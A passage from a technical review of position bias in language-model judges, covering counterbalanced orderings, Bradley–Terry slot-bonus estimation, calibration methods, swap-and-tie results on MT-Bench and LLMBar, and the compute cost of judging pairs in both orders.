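The first term on the right is the win rate that judging every pair in both orders would give on average, with half a point for each tie. The second is the error from the layout. Exact counterbalancing removes this error by making h one half, while coin tosses make h one half only on average.

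In the 2023 tests with ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna-13B won 2.5% of comparisons against ChatGPT when its answer came first and 82.5% when its answer came second. A counterbalanced test would be expected to give 42.5%. If coin tosses set the order on 80 questions, the share on which Vicuna's answer comes first has a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. An imbalance of that size would move Vicuna's win rate by about 4.5 points, or by about half a point if the two win rates differed by only 10 points. Exact counterbalancing takes no extra calls, so an evaluator who controls the order has little reason to rely on coin tosses.

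Within each pair of systems, each system has to come first equally often. Suppose x, y and z are equally good and the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time. If x always comes first against y, y against z, and z against x, each system comes first in half its comparisons and has an average win rate of 50%. But x appears to beat y, y to beat z, and z to beat x, each by 60 to 40.

Neither design makes a single verdict more reliable. In the earlier threshold model, one call gives the wrong verdict on 12.5% of pairs however the script assigns the slots. Balancing only ensures that about half of these errors favor each system. That is good enough for estimating a win rate, but not for choosing which of two drafts to send to a customer.

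### When the better answer always comes first

RewardBench shows what can happen without balancing. According to Norman and colleagues, its standard loader for judges that write out a verdict puts every preferred answer in slot A and every rejected answer in slot B, so a judge that always replied "A" would get a perfect score.

Cohen's kappa doesn't help with this layout, because it is 0 for any judge that makes at least one mistake, however accurate the judge is. Let p be the share of pairs on which the judge picks A. The human label is always A, so the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both p. Kappa is therefore (p − p) / (1 − p) = 0 whenever p < 1.

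Norman and colleagues had predicted for this reason that kappa on RewardBench would be no higher than 0.05. They then randomised the slots for each of the 2,981 pairs, as the benchmark's official script does, without changing the answers or labels. Kappa then ranged from 0.616 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.898 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Fixed placement can also make a judge look worse than it is. On one of the preference datasets in the previous section, DeepSeek-V3 was 54 points more accurate when the better answer came second. A test that always put the better answer first would understate the model's balanced accuracy by 27 points.

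This problem is milder for leaderboards that always show the reference answer first, because a slot bonus that is the same for every candidate does not change their ranking.

### More than two options

Two answers have only two possible orders, but n options have n factorial: 120 for five options and more than 3.6 million for ten. To balance positions, an evaluator needs only n of them. Moving the first option to the end of the list, again and again, puts each option in each position exactly once:

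| Ordering | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, used this kind of design on judges that grade one answer at a time. The judge reads a rubric describing what an answer needs for each score from 1 to 5, then picks a score. The rubric is itself a list of options, so the judge may favour certain positions in that list even though there is no second answer to swap.

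The experiment used the five orderings above and the same five reversed, so each score appeared twice in each position. A judge with no position preference would then pick each position 20% of the time, even if it gave nearly every answer a 4. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the first description 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-20B did the opposite, picking the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was almost even.

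The reversed orderings change which of two neighbouring scores comes first, but they don't create new neighbours. Scores 1 and 3, for example, are not next to each other in any of the ten lists. Like the rotated lists of options discussed earlier, this design balances position but not every effect of context.

To see whether balancing made the scores more accurate, Xu and colleagues averaged ten judgments per answer and measured the correlation with human ratings. They compared the balanced orderings with ten random orderings and with the usual order repeated ten times. Six judges and two datasets gave 12 comparisons:

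- Balanced orderings had a significantly higher correlation than the repeated order in eight, by 0.018 to 0.083, and a significantly lower one in none.
- Balanced and random orderings never differed by more than 0.015.
- Three balanced orderings gave 70% of the gain from ten, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%.

Exact balance therefore added little once there were several different orderings. Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage over repeating one order to removing bias, because both methods used ten calls. But the calls ran at temperature 0, where repeating a prompt gives almost the same score every time. Unlike those repeated calls, ten different orderings can also average out accidental differences between prompts, so the gain probably comes from both this averaging and the removal of bias.

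Switching from the usual order to balanced orderings changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias can't be the only cause, since GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, changed its top choice on 21% to 38%. Ties may explain some of the changes. A single ordering at temperature 0 gives mostly whole-number scores, so several of the four candidates will often tie for first place, while an average over ten orderings usually separates them.

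Changing the prompt was less effective than changing the order of the options. Telling the judge to ignore the order left the position preference at 99% of its original strength, while adding worked reference points for both ends of the scale cut it to 66%.

When one prompt asks for several scores, such as coherence, fluency and relevance, the order of these criteria can also affect the scores, and balancing the score list does not remove this effect. Criteria order significantly affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests, by up to 0.80 points on the five-point scale. An evaluator would have to rotate the criteria too.

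### Adding a slot bonus to the Bradley–Terry model

Balancing cancels the slot bonus without measuring it. A statistical model can estimate it from the same verdicts.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two systems' strengths is the log-odds that one beats the other, so a difference of 1 gives the stronger system a 73% chance. Davidson and Beaver added a term for the order within a pair in 1977, and Cai and colleagues use the same idea for language-model judges. With a first-slot bonus b, the log-odds that x beats y are

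- strength of x − strength of y + b, if x comes first
- strength of x − strength of y − b, if x comes second

A negative b means the judge favours the second slot. A computer finds the strengths and the bonus that make the observed verdicts most probable.

For example, suppose x wins 81.8% of 500 questions on which it comes first and 37.8% of another 500 on which it comes second. The log-odds are 1.5 and −0.5. Half their sum is 0.5, the difference in strength, and half their difference is 1, the slot bonus. This is the same calculation as averaging log-odds over both orders, so it also avoids the shrinkage from averaging probabilities, but it needs only one call per question. It works if the difference in strength and the slot bonus are each the same on every question.

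### When position and quality can be told apart

If x always comes first against y and wins 70% of the time, x may be better, the judge may favour the first slot, or both may be true. Asking more questions in the same order won't separate the two effects.

Cai and colleagues prove exactly when the model can separate the two. They represent each kind of comparison as an arrow from the system shown first to the one shown second. The arrows must connect all the systems, and at least one closed loop must have a nonzero total when each step along an arrow adds 1 and each step against an arrow subtracts 1. If both conditions hold, enough data will reveal the bonus.

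| Layout | Count round the loop | Can the model find the bonus? |
|---|---|---|
| x always first against y | no loop | no |
| x and y compared in both orders | 2 | yes |
| x first against y, y first against z, z first against x | 3 | yes |
| x first against y and z, y first against z | 1 | yes |
| Two reference systems always first against x and y | 0 | no |

This works because the differences in strength sum to zero around the loop. In the third layout, suppose the strengths of x, y and z are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the bonus is 1. Across the three comparisons, the first system's log-odds of winning are 1.5, 1.5 and 0. These sum to 3, which is three times the bonus.

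A loop of three systems always has an odd count, so it can't be zero. An evaluator who compares three systems with one another can therefore estimate the bonus even if each pair appears in only one order. A leaderboard that compares every candidate with one fixed reference can't do this, because it has no loops. If the bonus for the reference's slot and every candidate's strength both increased by the same amount, the predicted verdicts would stay the same.

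Loops of three depend heavily on the Bradley–Terry model being right, though. Suppose there is no slot bonus, x beats y by 1 and y beats z by 1, but x beats z by only 1.6 instead of the 2 that the model requires. With x first against y and z, and y first against z, the model would estimate a bonus of 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, which implies that the first of two equal answers wins 60% of the time. The model would also fit the three results perfectly, so the evaluator couldn't detect the error from the fit. Comparing some pairs in both orders gives more direct evidence of the bonus.

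The loop rule also doesn't guarantee a usable estimate from a small sample. If the judge picks the first answer every time, the best-fitting bonus is infinite.

### Estimates from one order, both orders and many judges

Liusie and colleagues estimated the bonus from single-order comparisons without using loops. If texts are paired and ordered at random, neither slot should contain better texts on average. The judge's mean probability for the first slot should then be about 0.5, and any excess is a sign of position bias.

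Their results are from 2024, and the models are now old. The mean was 0.51 for Mistral-7B and 0.78 for Llama2-7B. For a Bradley–Terry model, the correction subtracts the log-odds of this mean, which are 1.27 for Llama2-7B. If Llama2-7B gives the first text a probability of 0.70, its log-odds fall from 0.85 to −0.42, and the corrected probability is about 0.40. The corrected result favours the second text because the judge preferred the first by less than it usually does.

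In single-order tests, the correction greatly improved Llama2-7B's rankings and made little difference to Mistral-7B's, as expected. Corrected single-order comparisons did about as well as the same number of calls split between both orders. With few calls, they often did slightly better, probably because each call covered a new pair.

The method can underestimate the bonus when texts differ greatly in quality. Suppose the true bonus is 1.5 and the first text is better by 2 in half the pairs and worse by 2 in the rest. The judge picks the first text with probability 0.97 in the first half and 0.38 in the second. The mean is 0.67, which gives an estimated bonus of only 0.73. The method also depends on random assignment. With RewardBench's fixed layout, it would treat the preferred answers' real superiority as position bias and remove it.

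*BayesJudge* uses both orders because it gives every pair its own quality difference, θ, instead of giving each system one strength. It also has a separate term for ties. For a judge with position bias β, the log-odds that x wins rather than y, leaving ties aside, are

- 2θ + 2β, if x comes first
- 2θ − 2β, if x comes second

As in swap averaging, adding the two lines isolates θ and subtracting them isolates β. With only one order, a large θ can't be distinguished from a large β, and results from other pairs don't help because each pair has its own θ. The tie term cancels out of both lines, so frequent ties won't make a judge appear biased, as they may have in the position-bias figures of Norman and colleagues.

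Most judges return only verdicts, so *BayesJudge* can't calculate β from one pair. It starts with a range of possible values and narrows it as swapped pairs arrive. On 1,000 simulated comparisons, the estimate was 0.01 for a judge built without position bias and 1.40 for one built to favour the first slot. A β of 1.40 means that the first of two equal answers wins 94% of the time, ties aside. Leaving out the position term cut the probability the model gave to the actual verdicts in an average test comparison by about 40%.

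The simulated judges had a constant bias, as the model assumes. These results show that the method can recover such a bias, but not that real judges have one.

To test their model on real verdicts, Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, in both orders, on answers from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM. For one test, they took five judges with strong order effects, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept an unbalanced sample in which only 5% of comparisons were in reversed order. They used these verdicts and a small number of human labels to predict other human preferences.

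A method that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became much less accurate on the unbalanced sample. Adding eight artificial judges that responded only to position reduced its accuracy further, and also reduced the accuracy of a version of the researchers' own model without the slot bonus. The versions with a separate slot bonus for each judge remained stable on all three datasets. This is good evidence that the slot bonus can correct for an unbalanced design, at least when a few reversed comparisons are available.

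### Recalibrating the judge's probabilities

Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, took a more flexible approach that needs no human labels. Instead of estimating one bonus, they learn a function g that turns the judge's probability for "A" into a corrected probability. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a sample of pairs and get the judge's probability for "A" in three versions of each prompt. In the default version, A is answer x and comes first. In the next, A is still x but comes second. In the last, A comes first but is now y.
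2. Call these probabilities s₀, s₁ and s₂. An unbiased judge would have s₀ = s₁, because A is the same answer in both. It would also have s₀ + s₂ = 1, because A has changed from x to y.
3. Find the function g that comes closest to meeting both conditions, by minimising the sum over all pairs of [g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]².
4. Require g never to fall as the judge's probability rises, and fill in the values between the observed points with straight lines.
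5. Apply g to the judge's probability for each pair.

A function that always returned 0.5 would meet both conditions perfectly but be useless, so the last term in step 3 rewards g for distinguishing between x and y. The term's weight, λ, was 0.5 in the experiments.

Suppose the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.9 when x is labeled A and 0.6 when y is labeled A. Without correction, A wins both times. A function that maps 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.2 makes x win both times.

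Because g can only rise, it changes verdicts only by moving the cut-off. In this example, A might now win only if the judge gives "A" a probability above about 0.75. The curve can improve the probabilities in more complicated ways, but its effect on verdicts is the same as subtracting one fixed bonus.

The table shows results for three judges that are now out of date. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the judge's accuracy when A is correct and its accuracy when B is correct, so 0 means the two are equal. The MT-Bench figures exclude pairs that people called a tie.

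| Judge and benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, RewardBench | 65.8% | 68.1% | 15.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen-14B, RewardBench | 63.1% | 64.3% | 11.6 | 2.7 |
| ChatGPT, RewardBench | 65.3% | 67.1% | 16.8 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, MT-Bench | 67.1% | 70.6% | 16.4 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-14B, MT-Bench | 65.6% | 68.6% | 17.2 | 6.3 |
| ChatGPT, MT-Bench | 72.7% | 73.0% | 7.7 | 5.2 |

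The correction reduced the spread by more than half in five of the six cases, but accuracy rose by no more than 3.6 points. Moving the cut-off gives the judge no new information about the answers. It corrects the verdict on some pairs where the judge wrongly chose the favoured label, but makes it wrong on others where that choice was right.

Much of the inconsistency also remained. Li and colleagues measured agreement between the versions of each prompt with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of verdicts. Averaged over three benchmarks, Llama-3-8B's kappa rose only from 0.31 to 0.39. One reason may be that g takes only the probability of "A" as input, so it can't adjust its correction for whether A comes first or second. GPT-4o started at 0.78 and barely changed.

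The main experiments used the whole test set to learn g, which took at least three calls per pair. For ChatGPT, learning g from a tenth of the pairs gave most of the improvement. The evaluator also needs access to the judge's probabilities.

### Is the slot bonus stable?

Unlike swapping every pair, these methods assume that a single correction, learned from many comparisons, fits all the others. Liusie and colleagues use one bias parameter, *BayesJudge* and Cai and colleagues both use one bonus per judge, and Li and colleagues use one curve.

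A constant position bonus would also produce higher flip rates on close pairs and harder benchmarks, so those higher rates don't show that the bonus varies. To test whether it varies, an evaluator has to look for changes in the bonus itself. A change in its direction is the clearest sign that it does.

The rubric experiments are one such test. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each judge picked the last score description than the first. HANNA is a set of short stories, and Vicuna-Bench, like MT-Bench, contains chatbot answers.

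| Judge | HANNA | SummEval | MT-Bench | Vicuna-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | −7.5 | −11.0 | −5.7 | −10.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 | −4.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 15.4 | 19.9 | 7.3 | 4.5 |

Xu and colleagues describe the direction of the preference as consistent for each model, which is true of the three judges with the largest preferences, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-3-27B. But Gemma-3-12B leaned towards the last description on HANNA and the first on Vicuna-Bench, and its choices differed significantly from an even split on both. A single fixed preference can't easily explain that reversal. Changes in the size of the effect are weaker evidence against a fixed preference, because the same preference has less effect when the right score is obvious.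 These are also preferences among score descriptions, which may behave differently from preferences between two answers.

Pairwise judges also give mixed evidence. If the position bonus is constant and there is little noise, nearly all flips should favour the same slot. On the news summaries in *BayesJudge*, nearly all of Claude Haiku 4.5's flips did. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flipped in both directions, so either its bonus varied between pairs or noise caused many of the flips.

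Even Claude Haiku 4.5's bonus may not carry over to other material. Its flip rate was much lower on MT-Bench than on the summaries. If the bonus had been equally large on both, the judge would have to have been at least 99% sure of its choice without the bonus on nearly nine in ten MT-Bench pairs. It seems more likely that the bonus depended on the task or the prompt.

If the bonus varies by question type, subtracting a single estimate can introduce bias where there was none. Suppose two systems are equally good, x always comes first, and the judge gives the first slot a bonus of 1 on coding questions and none on writing questions. With equal numbers of each, the average bonus is 0.5. Subtracting it everywhere leaves x with a win rate of 62% on coding and 38% on writing. The overall win rate is still 50%, but x looks better than the other system at coding and worse at writing.

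Counterbalancing within each subject would give 50% on both, and it needs no assumption about the size of the bonus. Judging both orders also cancels the bonus within each pair. Statistical correction is an alternative, but *BayesJudge* recommends its model mainly for fairly uniform tasks. On a mixed test set, it is safer to swap a random sample of pairs from each subject and check that the estimated bonuses agree before applying one correction to the whole set.

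## What the corrections gain in accuracy and cost in compute

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. Whether the extra calls improve agreement with people depends on how the benchmark treats ties. An evaluator who only needs a win rate can usually learn more by using the extra calls on new questions.

### The same rule on two benchmarks

Soumik ran five judges on 400 MT-Bench pairs and 200 LLMBar pairs between April and June 2025. Newer models have since replaced several of these judges. Each judge evaluated every pair once with a minimal prompt and again under the swap-and-tie rule. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly, so a tie was correct only when the label was also a tie.

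| Judge | MT-Bench, one call | MT-Bench, swap-and-tie | LLMBar, one call | LLMBar, swap-and-tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The rule raised agreement on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points and lowered it on LLMBar by 1.5 to 11.1 points. (The paper's text gives larger losses for LLMBar than its table does.) Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain on MT-Bench is statistically significant, and it is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The losses of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on LLMBar remain significant after that correction.

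This is probably because people called a tie on 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs, while every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie there is always wrong. If a judge picks the right answer in one order and the wrong one in the other, a single call is right half the time, but the rule calls a tie and scores nothing. For a judge that never calls a tie itself, the rule therefore scores below the single-call average by half the flip rate. GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points would fit a flip rate of about 22%. Giving each tie half a point would remove the loss, so the loss doesn't show that the judge became worse at recognising good answers.

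On MT-Bench, however, calling more ties doesn't by itself raise agreement. With the minimal prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 called 98 ties, almost exactly as many as people did, but had the lowest agreement of the five judges. Many of its ties must have been on pairs that people didn't call ties.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results allow a more direct test. In a single call it picked a winner on 388 pairs and called 12 ties, and it was right on 264 pairs overall. The rule added 42 ties. If these had fallen at random on the 388 pairs with a winner, the expected change in correct verdicts would have been

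- 42 × (97 − 264) / 388 = −18

or a loss of 4.5 points. (The single call's correct ties cancel out of this calculation.) Instead, the judge gained 19 correct verdicts and lost 16. The same calculation for Llama 3.3 70B predicts a loss of 5.6 points, and the judge gained 3.0.

The added ties matched people's ties more often than chance would predict. Assuming the rule only turned wins into ties, people had also called a tie on 19 of the 42 pairs where it added one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on 26 of the 53 for Llama 3.3 70B. That is nearly half, compared with 24% of all pairs. A changed verdict is therefore some evidence that people would find the two answers equal, but about half the time they wouldn't. These counts are approximate because the judges ran at temperature 0.1, so some verdicts may have changed through noise.

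### Why Claude Sonnet 4's ties fell

Claude Sonnet 4's tie rate under the rule fell from 32.8% to 12.5%. Soumik attributes the drop to more consistent verdicts between orders, but the published counts suggest that it came mainly from the judge itself declaring fewer ties.

With the minimal prompt, the judge declared 98 ties from one call per comparison, and the rule raised this to 131. With the longer prompt, the total under the rule was 50. Any tie in the first order remains a tie under the rule, so the judge can't have declared more than 50 ties in that order. The ties it declared itself therefore fell by at least 48, more than half of the total fall of 81.

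The true share is probably larger. Soumik didn't report single-call results for the longer prompt, but a prompt that asked only for step-by-step reasoning produced 14 ties. If the longer prompt also produced about 14, the rule added about 36 more, compared with 33 under the minimal prompt, and the judge would have contradicted itself about as often under both prompts.

The other judges' results don't support Soumik's explanation either. With the longer prompt, ties under the rule rose from 54 to 62 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 67 to 80 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 51 to 65 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o had 83 ties with both prompts.

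### A better prompt or a second call

Asking the judge for reasoning takes one call, though a longer one. The table compares this with the most elaborate two-call method in Soumik's main results, in which the judge sees both orders and gives reasoning and scores on five criteria.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one call with reasoning | MT-Bench, two calls with reasoning and criteria | LLMBar, one call with reasoning | LLMBar, two calls with reasoning and criteria |
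|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.2% | 69.5% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.4% | 65.7% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.0% | 69.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 71.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

One call with reasoning never did worse than one call with the minimal prompt, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 7.2 points on MT-Bench and 13.0 on LLMBar. For that judge, changing the prompt improved agreement far more than swapping the answers did. The two-call method was better for four judges on MT-Bench, though by only 0.3 points for GPT-4o. It was worse for all five on LLMBar, where its ties again counted as errors.

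The choice of judge affected cost more than the number of calls did. Soumik estimates that the two-call method cost about $1 per 1,000 pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $15 with Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had higher agreement on MT-Bench, but the difference of six pairs in 400 is too small to show that it is the better judge. Soumik lists Llama 3.3 70B as free because the hosting service did not charge for it, but Norman and colleagues paid $0.90 per million tokens for the same model elsewhere.

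### Swapping in essay scoring

Some evaluations use pairwise verdicts to score individual texts. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) had language models compare pairs of student essays, then trained a small neural network on the verdicts to score each essay. They used 5,000 pairs for each essay topic and applied the swap-and-tie rule to every pair.

The table compares the results with and without the second order. Accuracy is measured by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large scoring errors more than small ones. ASAP contains essays by American school students, and TOEFL11 contains essays by learners of English.

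| Judge | Flip rate, ASAP | Kappa without and with swapping, ASAP | Flip rate, TOEFL11 | Kappa without and with swapping, TOEFL11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% | 0.611, 0.617 | 51.4% | 0.510, 0.536 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8% | 0.630, 0.635 | 39.0% | 0.588, 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 0.661, 0.670 | 23.8% | 0.628, 0.633 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | 0.633, 0.630 | 10.5% | 0.664, 0.658 |
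| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 0.649, 0.653 | 17.0% | 0.648, 0.645 |

The two judges with the highest flip rates on TOEFL11 had the largest gains, 0.026 and 0.020. No other gain exceeded 0.009, and three of the ten results got slightly worse. The judges are now old models, but the pattern makes sense, because the rule has little to correct when a judge rarely changes its verdict.

The study's design probably explains why Mistral-7B gained so little even though swapping changed half its verdicts. Shibata and Miyamura drew the pairs at random from all possible ordered pairs, so neither slot should contain better essays on average, even without swapping. The neural network also learns from many comparisons at once, which averages out some of the remaining errors.

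The comparison also favors swapping because the corrected runs used 10,000 calls per topic and the uncorrected runs used 5,000. Shibata and Miyamura found that accuracy generally rose with the number of pairs, so the uncorrected method might have improved as much or more with another 5,000 pairs judged in one order.

### The claim of 60% to 85%

In their review of earlier work, Norman and colleagues write that swapping raises a judge's consistency from roughly 60% to 85%, citing *Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). *Split and Merge* tests a different method, and its main results don't include that rise.

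The method, called PORTIA, cuts each answer into three parts at sentence boundaries and alternates them, so that the judge reads the first part of x, the first part of y, the second part of x, and so on. The judge then compares them again with y's parts first. If the two verdicts agree, PORTIA accepts them. Otherwise, it searches for cuts that put similar passages side by side and collects two more verdicts.

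The main results cover 16 combinations of judge and prompt, using models from 2023. Consistency rose from 53% to 73% on average. No combination rose from about 60% to about 85%. For example, Claude 2 went from 28.3% to 83.3% with one prompt, while GPT-4 went from 93.4% to 97.0%. Some of the increase probably comes from giving the judge a second attempt at a consistent verdict. A judge that picked winners at random would be consistent on 50% of pairs with one attempt and 75% with two.

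Evaluators swap the order of the answers to measure a judge's consistency, and combining the two verdicts afterwards doesn't make the judge more consistent. The combined result is independent of order by definition, however consistent the judge was. The figure of 60% to 85% is therefore not evidence for swapping.

### Calls, tokens and prices

Judging a pair in both orders, with k samples per order, takes 2k calls. The calls are independent, so an evaluator can run them in parallel.

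Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. Many charge less for reading the start of a prompt if the model's computations for it are already stored in a cache. The cache helps only up to the first difference between two prompts, because the computations for each token depend on all the text before it.

Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens of instructions, a 100-token question and two answers of 400 tokens each. Swapping the answers leaves only the first 300 of the 1,100 tokens reusable, so the model has to process both answers again, although their text hasn't changed. Repeated samples in the same order can reuse the whole prompt.

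Caching can give evaluators a reason to use an unbalanced design. If a leaderboard compares 20 systems with one reference answer and always puts the reference first, all 20 prompts for a question start with the same instructions, question and reference, which can be cached. If the candidate's answer comes first, the shared opening includes only the instructions and the question.

The next table uses list prices that Norman and colleagues recorded in April 2026. It assumes the 1,100-token prompt above and a 200-token reply, without caching or bulk discounts.

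| Judge | Price per million tokens read / written | 1,000 pairs, one order | 1,000 pairs, both orders | 1,000 pairs, three calls in each order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120B | $0.15 / $0.60 | $0.29 | $0.57 | $1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 / $2.50 | $0.83 | $1.66 | $4.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 / $5.00 | $2.10 | $4.20 | $12.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 / $12.00 | $4.60 | $9.20 | $27.60 |
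| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15.00 | $5.75 | $11.50 | $34.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 / $25.00 | $10.50 | $21.00 | $63.00 |

Even a 200-token reply is about half the cost with most of these judges. If Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead, judging 1,000 pairs in one order would cost $55.50, more than twice as much as judging them in both orders with 200-token replies.

Longer prompts can also cost more than swapping. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues added three examples of good judgments to GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4's consistency on their set of very similar answers rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, a gain of ten questions out of 80, but each call became four times as expensive. They kept the shorter prompt, partly because a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate and the examples might introduce new biases.

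### How to spend a fixed number of calls

Suppose an evaluator can make N calls and wants to estimate how often system x beats system y. The evaluator can judge N questions once each, with the order of the answers chosen at random, or judge N/2 questions in both orders.

For each question, take x's expected score in each order, with half a point for a tie, and average the two. The error in the estimated win rate then depends on three quantities:

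- v is the variance of this average between questions. It is large if x clearly wins some questions and clearly loses others.
- b is how far x's expected score moves above or below the average when x is in one slot or the other. If this differs between questions, b² is the mean of the squares.
- s is the variance between repeated calls with the same prompt.

With one call in a random order, the three sources of variation add up, so the variance of the estimated win rate is

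- (v + b² + s) / N

Judging a question in both orders cancels b and halves the call noise, but there are only half as many questions:

- (v + s/2) / (N/2) = (2v + s) / N

Judging in one order is therefore more precise whenever b² is smaller than v. Suppose v = 0.20, b = 0.1, s = 0.04 and N = 1,000, which fits two evenly matched systems and a judge that never declares a tie. The standard error is 1.6 points with one order and 2.1 points with both. To reach 1.6 points with both orders, the evaluator would need 880 questions and 1,760 calls.

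A second call on the same question can't reduce v, the largest source of error here, but a call on a new question can. Exact counterbalancing does slightly better than random order because it also removes the part of b that is the same on every question.

For a judge that never calls a tie and always repeats its verdict, the condition depends only on the flip rate. If the systems are evenly matched, b² is a quarter of the flip rate and v is a quarter of the share of pairs that don't flip, so judging in one order is more precise if the flip rate is below 50%. Most judges meet this condition on ordinary question sets, though some weaker ones don't on close pairs. Above 50%, judging in both orders gives a smaller standard error, but this can mislead. If every verdict flips, for example, the win rate is exactly 50% with a standard error of zero, but it contains no information about the systems.

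### When judging both orders is the better choice

The calculation assumes that more questions are available. A benchmark may have only 80, and the evaluator may want to know which system did better on only those questions. The variation between questions doesn't matter then, because the evaluator has judged all of them. With 160 calls and the same values of b and s, judging each question in both orders gives a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 1.9 points for choosing one order at random for each question and judging it twice in that order.

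New questions may also be expensive, because both systems have to answer them. Let g be the cost of getting a question and its two answers, measured in judge calls. Judging both orders is the better use of the total budget when

- g > (v − b²) / (b² + s/2)

which is about 6.3 with the values above. A short chatbot answer may well cost less than this, but a long programming task could cost much more than six calls to a judge. In that case, the evaluator should get as much as possible out of each pair of answers.

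Judging each pair only once, in a random order, also loses its advantage when individual verdicts matter, because randomizing the order doesn't make any single verdict more reliable. Judging both orders at least shows which pairs get a different verdict when the order changes. The evaluator can then average the judge's probabilities for those pairs or ask a person to decide.

### Swapping only the close pairs

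Since order effects matter most for pairs close in quality, an evaluator might make a second call only when the first verdict looks uncertain. If 30% of pairs need a second call, the average falls from 2 calls per pair to 1.3.

Swapping only the pairs that look close is difficult because the slot bonus also affects how close a pair looks. Suppose the judge gives the first slot a bonus of 2 in log-odds, and the evaluator swaps a pair only if the winner's probability is below 70%. In the table, x comes first in the first call.

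| x's advantage, log-odds | Probability for x in first slot | Probability for x in second slot | Second call? | Would the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 38% | 1% | yes | no |
| −1.5 | 62% | 3% | yes | yes |
| 0 | 88% | 12% | no | yes |
| 1.5 | 97% | 38% | no | yes |

The method misses two of the three pairs whose verdicts would change, including the one with equally good answers. It also uses a call on the first pair, where y is clearly better but the bonus makes the two answers look close in quality. A larger bonus makes the judge appear more confident on pairs with equally good answers.

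Repeating the call in the same order is no better as a test of uncertainty. In Norman and colleagues' MT-Bench tests, Qwen 3 8B almost never changed its verdict between identical calls, so an evaluator who swapped only the pairs where repeated calls disagreed would miss at least 95% of the verdicts that flip when the order is swapped. The repeated call would also use as much compute as swapping the pair.

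Selective swapping works better if the evaluator first estimates the position bonus from a random sample judged in both orders. If the judge reliably favours the first slot, a win for the second answer doesn't need checking, because that answer would do even better in the first slot. A win for the first answer needs checking only if its lead is less than twice the bonus.

In the earlier threshold model, with a bonus of 0.5 points and advantages spread evenly from −2 to 2, only 25% of pairs need a second call. Swapping only those pairs gives the same verdicts as swapping every pair, but takes 1.25 calls per pair instead of 2. If the API returns only verdicts, the evaluator has to recheck every win for the first answer, which takes about 1.63 calls per pair.

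These savings depend on the judge having little noise and a bonus of roughly constant size and direction. On the news summaries in *BayesJudge*, nearly all of Claude Haiku 4.5's flips favoured the second slot, so an evaluator could skip the second call whenever the first answer won. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's flips went both ways, so the same shortcut would miss many of them. Assigning the slots at random in the first call adds almost no compute and keeps any missed flips from consistently favouring one system.

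## Why biases about content survive the corrections

The corrections described so far deal with an answer's position. A judge may also have a content-based bias, which is a preference, beyond what quality warrants, for a feature such as length, formatting or authorship. Neither judging both orders nor balancing the slots removes this bias, because the feature stays with the answer in either position.

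### The argument in four premises

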